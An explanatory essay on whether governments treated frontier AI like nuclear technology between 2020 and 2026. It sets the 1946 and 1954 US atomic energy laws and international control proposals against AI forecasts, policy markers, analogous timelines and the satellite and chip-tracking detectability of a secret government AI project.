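# Whether governments treated frontier AI like nuclear technology, 2020 to 2026

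## What did governments do with nuclear technology?

Between 2020 and 2026, many researchers, company heads and officials compared advanced artificial intelligence to nuclear technology. Some expected governments to act on the comparison by taking over the leading laboratories, making their research secret, or putting the field under an international body. Nuclear-style treatment here means the mix of state ownership, legal secrecy, licensing, control of inputs and international control that governments applied to nuclear technology from the 1940s on. The question is whether they treated frontier AI in anything like the same way.

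Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for highly capable foundation models (large models that serve many different tasks) that could have dangerous capabilities. The main developers are commercial firms. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

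Whether governments treated AI like nuclear technology matters because people already use the comparison to make plans. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, and notes that policymakers use the analogy too. Some proposals call for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, others for a state programme like the one that built the bomb. Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that non-state actors play a large part in its development. If governments took another course, plans that assume a state takeover or a secrecy law need a different basis. The comparison is also ambiguous, because the United States alone wrote two quite different nuclear regimes within eight years.

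### From fission to the bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann proved in Berlin that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. By March 1939 other experiments had indicated that each split releases two or three neutrons. These neutrons can split other nuclei, so a chain reaction was conceivable, and with it an enormously powerful bomb.

Physicists, rather than officials, made the first attempts to keep fission research secret. As Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to withhold their fission results because he feared that Nazi Germany would use them. The effort failed that year because the leading French group did not join and American scientists disagreed about whether secrecy was needed. In April 1940 an admiral who sat in on the government's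 uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June a committee of scientists was reviewing fission papers before journals printed them. One paper that scientists withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never had enough of it.

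President Roosevelt decided in October 1941 to speed up work on an atomic bomb, and the Army took charge on June 17, 1942, three years before the first bomb test. Its Manhattan Project extended military secrecy, for the first time, to large numbers of people in private companies and universities. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that each person know only what his own job required. The project tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 (the Trinity test), and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* counts Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, because few people had known that the project existed. On August 11 the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that left out how to construct a bomb.

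### The monopoly of 1946

Congress had to decide what should replace the Army's control. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada. The bill that became law on August 1, 1946, was much stricter.

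The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and required it to compensate the previous owners. The commission also owned all plants that produced such material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private parties could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer more than trivial quantities of mined ore, and the commission could requisition supplies. The act also revoked existing patents on inventions useful solely for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material.

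The president appointed the commission's five civilian members with the Senate's consent. Besides regulating, the commission had its own divisions for research, production, engineering and military application. It could make atomic bombs, but only with the president's express consent, given at least once a year. If the armed forces' liaison committee objected to a decision, the secretary of war or of the navy could take the dispute to the president. Companies could run the commission's plants under contract but could not own them.

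The law allowed private use under licence, but two conditions left almost no room for it in practice. The commission had to report to Congress on each kind of use and wait ninety days before licensing it. Outside research, it also could not license any activity that produced fissionable material along the way. A reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium as it runs, so this second condition ruled out the obvious kind of power station. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call the result "a virtual Government monopoly of the technology".

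Congress also created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and its use in generating power. Information normally becomes secret when an official decides that it should. Quist explains that Restricted Data is instead "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it originates, whether or not the government owns it or helped produce it, so even a privately funded physicist could create a state secret. The commission's only power over the classification of such data was to release it, and it could do so only if it found that publication would not harm the common defence.

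Anyone who passed on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. The FBI investigated the character, associations and loyalty of people who sought access. Congress also forbade any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until it had declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, a partner in the wartime project.

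This first regime, in which the state owned the material and the plants that produced it, is the monopoly model.

### The authority that nobody built

The ban on exchange with other countries anticipated a treaty. Under the 1946 law, a later international agreement would override any conflicting clause, and the United Nations was already considering a plan for one.

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, says the authority would have held a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. The consultants had little faith in inspection. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they reasoned that an authority that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new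 threats, whereas one that ran the plants itself would stay at the forefront of the field.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to several presidents, presented the American version on June 14, 1946. The authority would own and control every "dangerous" part of the fuel cycle, including uranium mining and enrichment, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005). Baruch added a demand that violators be punished swiftly, with no veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and proposed the Gromyko Plan, which would have banned the weapons first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists the Gromyko Plan as the last of seven proposals made in under two years.

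They attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, put more weight on fairness, because Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The two accounts are compatible. No state ever handed its nuclear programme to an international authority of this kind, so people who call for Baruch-style control of AI are asking for something that governments discussed for nuclear technology but did not do.

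### The licences of 1954

Congress undid much of the monopoly law eight years after passing it. Walker and Wellock trace the change chiefly to the fear that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian reactors and win over countries that needed power. A shortage of electricity mattered less. One commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The same Cold War rivalry had earlier justified the monopoly. Industry spokesmen also told Congress in 1953 that they could make no progress without access to data.

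The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms own and run reactors under federal licence. A commercial licence could last up to forty years. Applicants had to meet safety standards and share technical data with the Atomic Energy Commission, and foreign-owned or foreign-controlled companies could not get a licence. The commission first issued a construction permit if it found "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. Once the plant was built and met the safety requirements, the commission issued a licence to load fuel and operate. Because designs were so new, the commission judged each application separately and let construction start while safety questions were still open.

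The government kept sole control of weapons. It also owned all plutonium and enriched uranium, even inside private reactors, and charged commercial users for them. In a war or emergency declared by Congress, the commission could suspend licences, take back its material and operate private plants, with compensation for damage. The Restricted Data category remained, although Walker and Wellock credit the law with ending the government's monopoly on technical data. Cooperation with other countries became possible if the partner guaranteed not to use the material for any military purpose. Government ownership of nuclear material remained compulsory until an amendment of August 1964, according to the notes to the US Code on GovInfo, the government's online publisher of statutes.

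Private industry was slow to build nuclear plants. By August 1955 five companies or consortiums had announced plans for them, which pleased the Atomic Energy Commission but disappointed the Democrats on its oversight committee in Congress. In 1956 two of those Democrats proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself, but the bill narrowly failed. The commission had three conflicting jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. In 1956 it granted a permit for a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie despite reservations from its own panel of safety experts. Congress ended this arrangement in 1974 and created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

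This second regime is the licensing model. Applied to AI, the monopoly model would mean that the state takes over the laboratory, while the licensing model would leave it with its shareholders, who would need government permission to build and operate, much as an airline or drug maker does. A forecast that governments will treat AI "like nuclear" cannot be checked until it is clear which model the forecaster meant.

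### Inspection instead of ownership

International control did come, but in a weaker form than Baruch had proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses and checks that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. States keep their mines and reactors. According to an account of the 1946 report by Y-12, the American uranium plant at Oak Ridge, the agency relies on the same inspections that the report had dismissed.

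The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave those inspections a wider legal basis. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted the agency's safeguards. The five states that had already tested weapons kept them and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Supplier states later agreed on which exports to restrict. Boudreaux and colleagues, again in Hatz's review, argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. On that view, the treaty came long after Hiroshima because it had to wait for those conditions, not because diplomacy was slow, and a few years without an AI treaty would be weak evidence that none will come.

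### Talk and measures

Much of the evidence about AI consists of speeches, so it helps to have a test for when alarming words have turned into policy. The theory of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others of the "Copenhagen School" developed from the late 1980s, provides one. In their definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007) and paraphrased here, an actor declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value (the "referent object", such as a nation), and an audience accepts the claim, which makes urgent and exceptional measures possible. Until the audience accepts it, the declaration is only a "securitizing move", as Léonard and Kaunert put it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the exceptional measures as those for a threat that normal rules and procedures cannot handle.

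The American debate of 1946 fits the scheme fairly well. Advocates of tight control presented the loss of atomic secrets as a danger to the nation, and Congress agreed and passed an unprecedented secrecy law.

Other cases are harder because the theory is vague about what counts as acceptance. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* summarizes the criticisms. One is that there may be several audiences who disagree. In 2003, Tony Blair failed to win the British public's support for the Iraq war but won the vote in Parliament. The review therefore distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. It also discusses the political scientist Jackson's suggestion that a change in policy could indicate success, but objects that policies change by degrees. Some scholars reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics.

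Formal mandates and changes in policy are more useful than public statements for comparing how governments acted, since anyone can look them up. Statements are a poor guide to policy. Eisenhower described the horror of nuclear war to the United Nations in December 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen device, yet within nine months Congress had opened the reactor business to private firms. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, began without any public alarm. A government can likewise describe AI as a bomb while treating the companies that make it like any other business, through purchases, subsidies and voluntary agreements.

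Some measures are also stronger evidence of nuclear-style treatment than others. A licence to operate is weak evidence, because states license medicines and airlines too. State ownership of a firm's product would be strong evidence, as would a law that made private research secret from its creation. According to Quist, American law applies that rule only to atomic information.

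## Who predicted that AI would follow the nuclear path?

Most people who compared AI to nuclear technology said that governments should treat the two alike, but few predicted that governments would. A proposal for an atomic agency for AI, for example, is not a failed prediction if nobody founds the agency. A forecast has to name something that governments will do, and it is hard to test unless it also gives a date.

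### Proposals on a nuclear model

Allen and Chan made one of the earlier comparisons between AI and nuclear technology in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 report for Harvard's Belfer Center. According to Hatz, they evaluated how the United States had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology, considering goals such as keeping American leadership, supporting peaceful use and limiting catastrophic risk. They treated nuclear technology as one of four possible models and did not predict that Washington would choose it.

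The best-known call for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came from OpenAI, which would itself be subject to inspection. On May 22, 2023, three of the company's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any that existed. According to the post, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* (2023), the authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they released a model. The post also suggested two ways to coordinate developers: governments could set up a joint project for many of the existing efforts, or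 developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. In June 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders did not say when the agency would be needed, and neither they nor Guterres said that states would create it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024), and all twelve members approved it. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and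 data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority a government order can carry.

The recommendation resembled the Manhattan Project more in name than in substance. Both relied on contractors, but the recommendation did not ask for state ownership, a secrecy law or a licence, and it set no deadline. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter described it as a call for "a militarized race" that rested on "threadbare evidence".

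*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adapts an idea from a later period of nuclear history, mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival states can attack each other's critical AI infrastructure, which could deter any of them from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Hatz lists two further parts of the strategy: using AI to make the United States more competitive, and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. The deterrence argument includes a conditional forecast that a state that tried for dominance should expect threats or sabotage, but it does not require any government to own a laboratory.

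### What Hatz's 43 works have in common

The scholarly literature Hatz reviewed is also mostly advice, partly because of how she selected it. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that linked AI to nuclear technology or its governance, and followed up reference lists. She left out works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and those that only proposed extending existing treaties to cover particular military uses of AI. She also excluded any work that made no recommendation for governing AI or reducing its risks, so a paper that only predicted a government takeover would not have qualified.

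Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas:

- **The early development of a transformative technology.** Ord, for instance, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that secrecy would not keep rivals far behind, so developers should not put off safety work in the hope of a long lead.
- **International security.** This group includes the deterrence proposals and plans to control AI chips in the way that states control fissile material.
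- **International institutions and agreements.** The atomic agency is a frequent model here, and most of the analyses also stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** These authors turn to nuclear power stations for lessons on licensing, liability and the reporting of accidents.

Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ greatly. Writers can draw on nuclear history for concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War, and for warnings about what will not work. Radical ideas for AI are also easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed a similarly radical one, handing atomic energy to an international authority.

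This is a reasonable defence of the analogy as a tool for thinking, but it makes the analogy much less useful as a forecast. Governments can be expected to repeat a policy only if the conditions that produced it recur, and Hatz says the writers she discusses can do without those similarities. Some of them cite a nuclear institution to argue that it would fail for AI. The size of the literature is therefore weak evidence of how likely governments were to take a nuclear-style course.

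### A government project by 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", and later wrote that it would be under way "by late 26/27/28". He called the claim descriptive rather than normative, but he also argued at length that such a project was the only sane option.

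He expected events to unfold roughly as they had before the Manhattan Project. Each jump in AI capability would convince more scientists, executives and officials that AGI was close. Then a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helped novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had got into American laboratories, would push the government to act. He also compared this to early 2020, when Congress went within weeks from neglecting Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income on it. The forecast is hard to check early because it is consistent with a government doing very little until 2027. It also depends on continued progress in AI, since nothing would trigger the response if progress stalled.

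Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not be "literal nationalization". He thought the Pentagon might deal with AI companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud companies. He noted that private firms make parts of nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, so his project would be unusually private by that standard. Companies would be free to pursue civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed.

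His forecast is much closer to the government's nuclear monopoly of 1946 than to the licences of 1954. He also wrote that the leading laboratories would merge, that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and that the government would be "at the helm", so ordinary defence contracts would not be enough to prove him right. A licensing law would not count either. He thought that people who proposed licences for frontier AI were making a category error, and that regulation might make sense only if AI developed more slowly.

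In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner also predicted that the laboratories would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest, unless they improved their security. Outsiders can hardly test this prediction, because a successful theft may stay secret for years.

The *AI 2027* scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, also gives dates. It describes one plausible future in detail, so a missed date counts against it less than it would against a firm prediction. In the scenario, the Chinese state begins to merge the country's AI research into a single effort in 2026. The leading American company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, develops closer ties with defence and intelligence officials, and in late 2027 company executives and government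 representatives sit together on an oversight committee. OpenBrain stays in private hands, so even with superhuman AI in 2027, the scenario does not include an American government takeover like that of nuclear technology in 1946.

### Two framings that predict different things

Many of these writers compared AI to nuclear technology and also described it as the object of an arms race, often on the same page. The two descriptions lead to different expectations about policy.

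Officials who think of AI as nuclear technology see the technology itself as dangerous, whoever holds it. One would expect them to restrict everyone, including their own companies, through a state monopoly or at least a licence to build, secrecy imposed by law and, in time, some form of international control. Officials who think of AI as an arms race see the danger as a rival getting ahead. One would expect them to deny that rival chips and know-how, bring AI into the armed forces, help their own companies build faster, and keep domestic rules light because rules might slow those companies down.

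Controls on chip exports fit both predictions, so they cannot show which one was correct. The government's treatment of domestic companies is better evidence. A law requiring American companies to get permission before training large models would support the nuclear prediction. The arms-race prediction would gain support if the government dropped safety rules to beat China.

Cold War rivalry helped justify the US government's monopoly on nuclear technology in 1946, and then helped undo it in 1954. This history only partly supports the argument that competition with China must end in a state takeover of AI.

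*Situational Awareness* contains both expectations. Aschenbrenner wanted the project to win a race against authoritarian powers, but also wanted a non-proliferation regime in which other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the benefits. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used a nuclear name for what is almost purely an arms-race programme. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals that Hatz reviews, deliberately combines the two expectations. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits while restricting supplies to countries that stay outside.

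According to Hatz, researchers also tend to agree that the term "arms race" does not describe AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a specific weapon. Many prefer "technology race" and keep "arms race" for military applications.

### Forecasts of a milder course

The main objection to the nuclear comparison predates ChatGPT. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine than a nuclear device. Armies depend on the combustion engine, but no government has nationalised every use of it.

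In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, gave the most direct answer to Aschenbrenner. They agreed with him that national security would draw the US government deeper into frontier AI, but disagreed about the form its involvement would take. They expected "soft nationalisation", in which the government would gain influence one measure at a time while the companies remained private, and would take full ownership only as a last resort.

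Their first reason was the industry's size. It had more than $1 trillion in private investment and tens of thousands of workers. Several laboratories belonged to companies that were each worth over $1 trillion and had built their business plans around AI, so a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance. Cheng and Katzke also thought that American policymakers trusted private competition and would fear losing the lead over China if they ended it. Their last reason was that the government mostly wanted control over particular things, such as military uses and access by rivals, which it could get without ownership.

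They sorted the available measures into thirteen groups, each running from mild to severe:

- In oversight and management, the government could demand regular reports, place permanent liaison officers inside a laboratory or appoint members of its board.
- It could sign a single contract with a company, or at the other extreme fold the company's key teams into a federal agency.
- Rules on development could range from reporting large training runs to licensing them or banning them. Similar rules could cover customers, uses and computing power.
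- For staff and research, the options included security clearances, limits on foreign travel and the classification of results.
- The government could set standards for cybersecurity and for containing dangerous models.
- On the financial side it could tax AI profits, buy a minority stake, hold a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, or buy the company outright.

This list is so broad that it weakens the forecast. It covers almost any new policy, including measures that governments apply to ordinary industries, and Cheng and Katzke set no deadline. Several items, such as resident inspectors, come from nuclear practice, so a government could follow the soft path and still end up with a nuclear-style regime in everything but ownership.

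These obstacles might also matter less in a crisis. The cost of compensating shareholders, for example, would probably not stop a government that believed superintelligence was about to decide the balance of power. Aschenbrenner assumes that officials will come to believe this within a few years, while Cheng and Katzke assume that officials still think of AI as a valuable industry with security risks. Much of the disagreement is about which belief will prevail in Washington, and how soon.

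Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, rejected the shared premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly no matter how quickly the models improve. They oppose non-proliferation policies and would rather make society more resilient to misuse. The paper combines a forecast about technology with advice to governments. It implies ordinary regulation, but a government that disagreed with the forecast could still impose drastic controls.

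In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology because some AI failures could be catastrophic and irreversible. But he does not extend the comparison to the remedy, warning that treaties may be too slow because models spread easily once someone releases them. He favours audits, incident reports and export controls.

The forecasts differ a good deal in how easily evidence could count against them:

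| Forecast | What would support it | What would count against it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness: government project | The leading US laboratories merge under government direction | AGI arrives and the laboratories remain separate and private | End of 2028 at the latest |
| *AI 2027*: closer state control | China centralises its AI research; US officials share oversight of a private leader | Chinese laboratories stay separate; US officials keep their distance | 2026 for China, 2027 for the United States |
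| Cheng and Katzke: soft nationalisation | Washington adds controls step by step and leaves ownership private | An outright takeover, or a lasting retreat from control | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: normal technology | AI spreads through the economy over decades | Rapid, economy-wide upheaval | None |

Late 2026 was near the start of the period in which Aschenbrenner expected the project. If no such project existed by then, his earliest date would be wrong, but his prediction could still come true later.

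## What would a nuclear-style path have looked like by 2026?

A government that treated AI like nuclear technology would have changed seven things, each of which has a precedent in nuclear policy: who owns the large computing clusters, whether the law makes research secret, whether developers need a licence, who can get chips, what know-how foreigners can receive, who pays for AI development, and whether an international body has any power over it.

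| Marker and nuclear original | Equivalent for AI | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public ownership.** The state owned fissionable material and the plants that made it | Federal title to large training clusters and to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | The state owns the leading clusters or weights, or a majority of a leading developer | The state holds a minority stake, or runs its own frontier-scale cluster beside private ones | Clusters, weights and shares stay private |
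| **Secrecy imposed by law.** Restricted Data was secret from its creation | Training methods secret from birth, even in a privately funded laboratory | A statute makes private frontier research secret automatically | Officials classify particular private results or forbid their publication | Companies decide what to keep secret |
| **A licence to build or release.** Reactor owners needed a construction permit and an operating licence | A permit to train a model above a set size, and another to release it | Training or release without prior approval is illegal | Tests or reports are compulsory, or officials block single releases without a licensing law | Testing is voluntary |
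| **Controlled inputs.** Uranium ore could not change hands without a licence | A licence and a register for advanced AI chips | Domestic buyers need a licence too | Only exports need one | Anyone can buy |
| **Controlled transfer of know-how.** Congress barred exchanges even with Britain | A licence before weights or methods reach foreigners | The rule covers weights and methods, including disclosure to foreign staff at home | The rule covers weights alone, or a single model or country | Companies share as they please |
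| **The state as founder and main customer.** The Army paid for the bomb and took all the output | Public money for most frontier training | The state supplies most of the leading developers' funds or revenue | Agencies depend on the models and buy many of them, but private money dominates | The state is a minor customer |
| **International control.** Baruch proposed an international owner; states later accepted inspectors | Inspectors with access to training clusters | A binding treaty with inspection | A binding treaty without inspection | Declarations, summits and dialogues |

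A total score out of seven would mean little, because the state monopoly of 1946 and the licensing system of 1954 produce different patterns of answers. The monopoly gets a "yes" on ownership, secrecy and state funding. Under the licensing system, private firms can own the plants, and the most important feature is the licence.

Formal criteria can also miss informal power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* puts less weight on ownership than on who has custody of a model, who may use it and who can stop its release. It expects control to begin with reports and tests, then extend to conditions on training and release, and then to classified work inside the companies, with seizure only after those fail. Officials who can stop a release with a phone call have much of an owner's power, so a blocked release counts as "partly" even where no licensing law exists.

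### The calendar

The nuclear measures came years apart, so a comparison with AI has to establish when each would have been due. Several of the studies that Hatz reviewed compare the present to 1938 to 1945, because physicists then knew that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had built one. The discovery of fission is therefore a natural starting point for the nuclear timeline. The obvious starting points for AI are June 2020, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, and November 2022, when it released ChatGPT.

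The nuclear dates in the table come mostly from the US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, and the rest is arithmetic.

| Nuclear event | Time since fission (December 1938) | Match if GPT-3 stands for fission | Match if ChatGPT does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government committee on uranium, October 1939 | 10 months | April 2021 | September 2023 |
| Roosevelt speeds up the work, October 1941 | 2 years 10 months | April 2023 | September 2025 |
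| Manhattan Engineer District, August 1942 | 3 years 8 months | February 2024 | July 2026 |
| First bomb test, July 1945 | 6 years 7 months | January 2027 | June 2029 |
| Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 7 years 8 months | February 2028 | July 2030 |
| Licences for private reactors, August 1954 | 15 years 8 months | February 2036 | July 2038 |

On a nuclear-style timeline, an AI counterpart to the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that built the bomb, was due by July 2026 at the latest. A counterpart to the atomic-energy law was not due before 2028. The absence of such a law in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a nuclear course, because a country on a slow nuclear path could have the same laws as one that would never take that path. The absence of international control is even weaker evidence, because the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957,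 which corresponds to the late 2030s at the earliest.

The absence of a secret state project is stronger evidence, because on the nuclear timetable one would have existed by the end of 2026. How much stronger depends on the starting point. The project would have been almost three years late by then if the count starts with GPT-3, but only a few months late if it starts with ChatGPT, which is well within the error of such a rough comparison.

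Other starting points are defensible. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind both systems, in June 2017. A count from that date would put the law in February 2025, and its absence would matter more. A sceptic could instead start with Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in 2026 because of its hacking ability. That would put the project around 2030 and the law around 2034.

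### Do wartime dates apply in peacetime?

Roosevelt and his advisers feared a German bomb, and the Army took over the work six months after Pearl Harbor. A government at peace might move much more slowly. If it took twice as long to start a project, the matching dates would be October 2027 and March 2030, so the absence of a project in 2026 would show very little.

The war explains only part of this, though, because the government also acted when the country was not at war. Roosevelt ordered the work sped up on October 9, 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, and Congress passed the 1946 law a year after the fighting ended. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By the end of January 1950, months before the Korean War, President Truman had told the Atomic Energy Commission to hurry the development of a thermonuclear weapon. In that case, a rival's success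 was enough to make the government act. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough among the events that could push Washington towards direct control.

However, rivalry does not make a government-run AI project certain. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* says it is plausible that advanced AI will be essential to military competition, but disputes Aschenbrenner's inference that the national security state will therefore take over the research.

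A modern project could also start faster than the Manhattan Project did. When the Army took over in June 1942, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the Army had to build an industry from nothing. A government starting an AI project could take over working laboratories and data centres. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months. So although the wartime dates are probably too early for the political decision, the construction that follows it may go faster than it did in the war.

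### A history under the monopoly model

Suppose that the American government had followed the nuclear timetable from GPT-3 onwards.

In 2021 a small federal committee begins to coordinate AI research. By the end of the year, the leading developers are voluntarily checking one another's papers and withholding the most useful ones. In 2022 a civilian research council awards contracts, requires security clearances and tells each team only what it needs to know. This closely follows the nuclear history. According to Quist, civilian science administrators compartmentalized research before the Army did, partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets.

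On a nuclear-style path, the president would have ordered faster work on frontier AI in the spring of 2023, and the Defense Department would have taken charge in February 2024. General Groves picked Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Hanford within four months. At that pace, the AI project would have had its sites by the summer of 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have become contractors and pooled their chips, and their best researchers would have moved to a closed town like Los Alamos. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how families at Los Alamos lived in government housing while the authorities monitored their contact with the outside world.

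Through 2025 and 2026, the project builds up its computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of national income at its peak, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. The Apollo programme reached about twice that share. They calculate that a national project could assemble computing power equal to 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2027. Much of this would come from pooling the country's chips, since they found that private purchases were already on track to reach about the same total. Pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to put the project's orders ahead of everyone else's.

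On a nuclear-style path, the public would have noticed by late 2026 that the best commercial models were no longer improving and that chips were hard to buy. The first test would be a month or two away. Congress would not pass a law giving the government ownership of clusters and making training methods secret from the moment they are created until 2028. If ChatGPT is treated as the equivalent of the discovery of fission instead, the Defense Department would have taken over only in July 2026 and would still be choosing sites.

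### A history under the licensing model

An exact copy of the nuclear licensing model would not arrive before 2036, because Congress kept nuclear technology under a government monopoly for eight years before it allowed private licenses. But AI already had private owners, so legislators could have skipped the monopoly. In a plausible version, Congress would have held hearings in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and passed a law in 2024 creating a federal AI commission.

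In 2025 the commission would have decided how much computing power makes a training run subject to the law. Developers would have registered their clusters and submitted technical data, and foreign-controlled companies could not have applied for permits. The commission would have granted its first training permits in 2026. That is about the pace of the Atomic Energy Commission, which issued its disputed permit for the Lake Erie reactor two years after the 1954 law. Developers would have needed a second approval before releasing a model. The government might also have owned the most advanced chips and rented them out, as it did with reactor fuel until 1964.

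A licensing regime has to be public because companies must know about a licence to apply for it, so anyone can check whether one existed by late 2026. Only a regime based on the monopoly model could be hidden from outsiders.

### Could a secret project exist unseen?

The Manhattan Project is the best reason to take the possibility of a secret AI project seriously. It built three large sites and stayed hidden from the public until Hiroshima. A large AI project would be much harder to hide because satellites can now photograph sites like Oak Ridge.

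A large data centre's electricity use is the hardest thing about it to hide. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much as a small city. The transmission lines it needs are visible even on public satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Berg and Ho's national project would draw 7.4 gigawatts, 740 times the detection limit.

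Chips also leave records, because very few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If a state actively hid its site, they could not rule out a cluster equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. These limits are uncertain, because the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and there is very little research on deliberate concealment.

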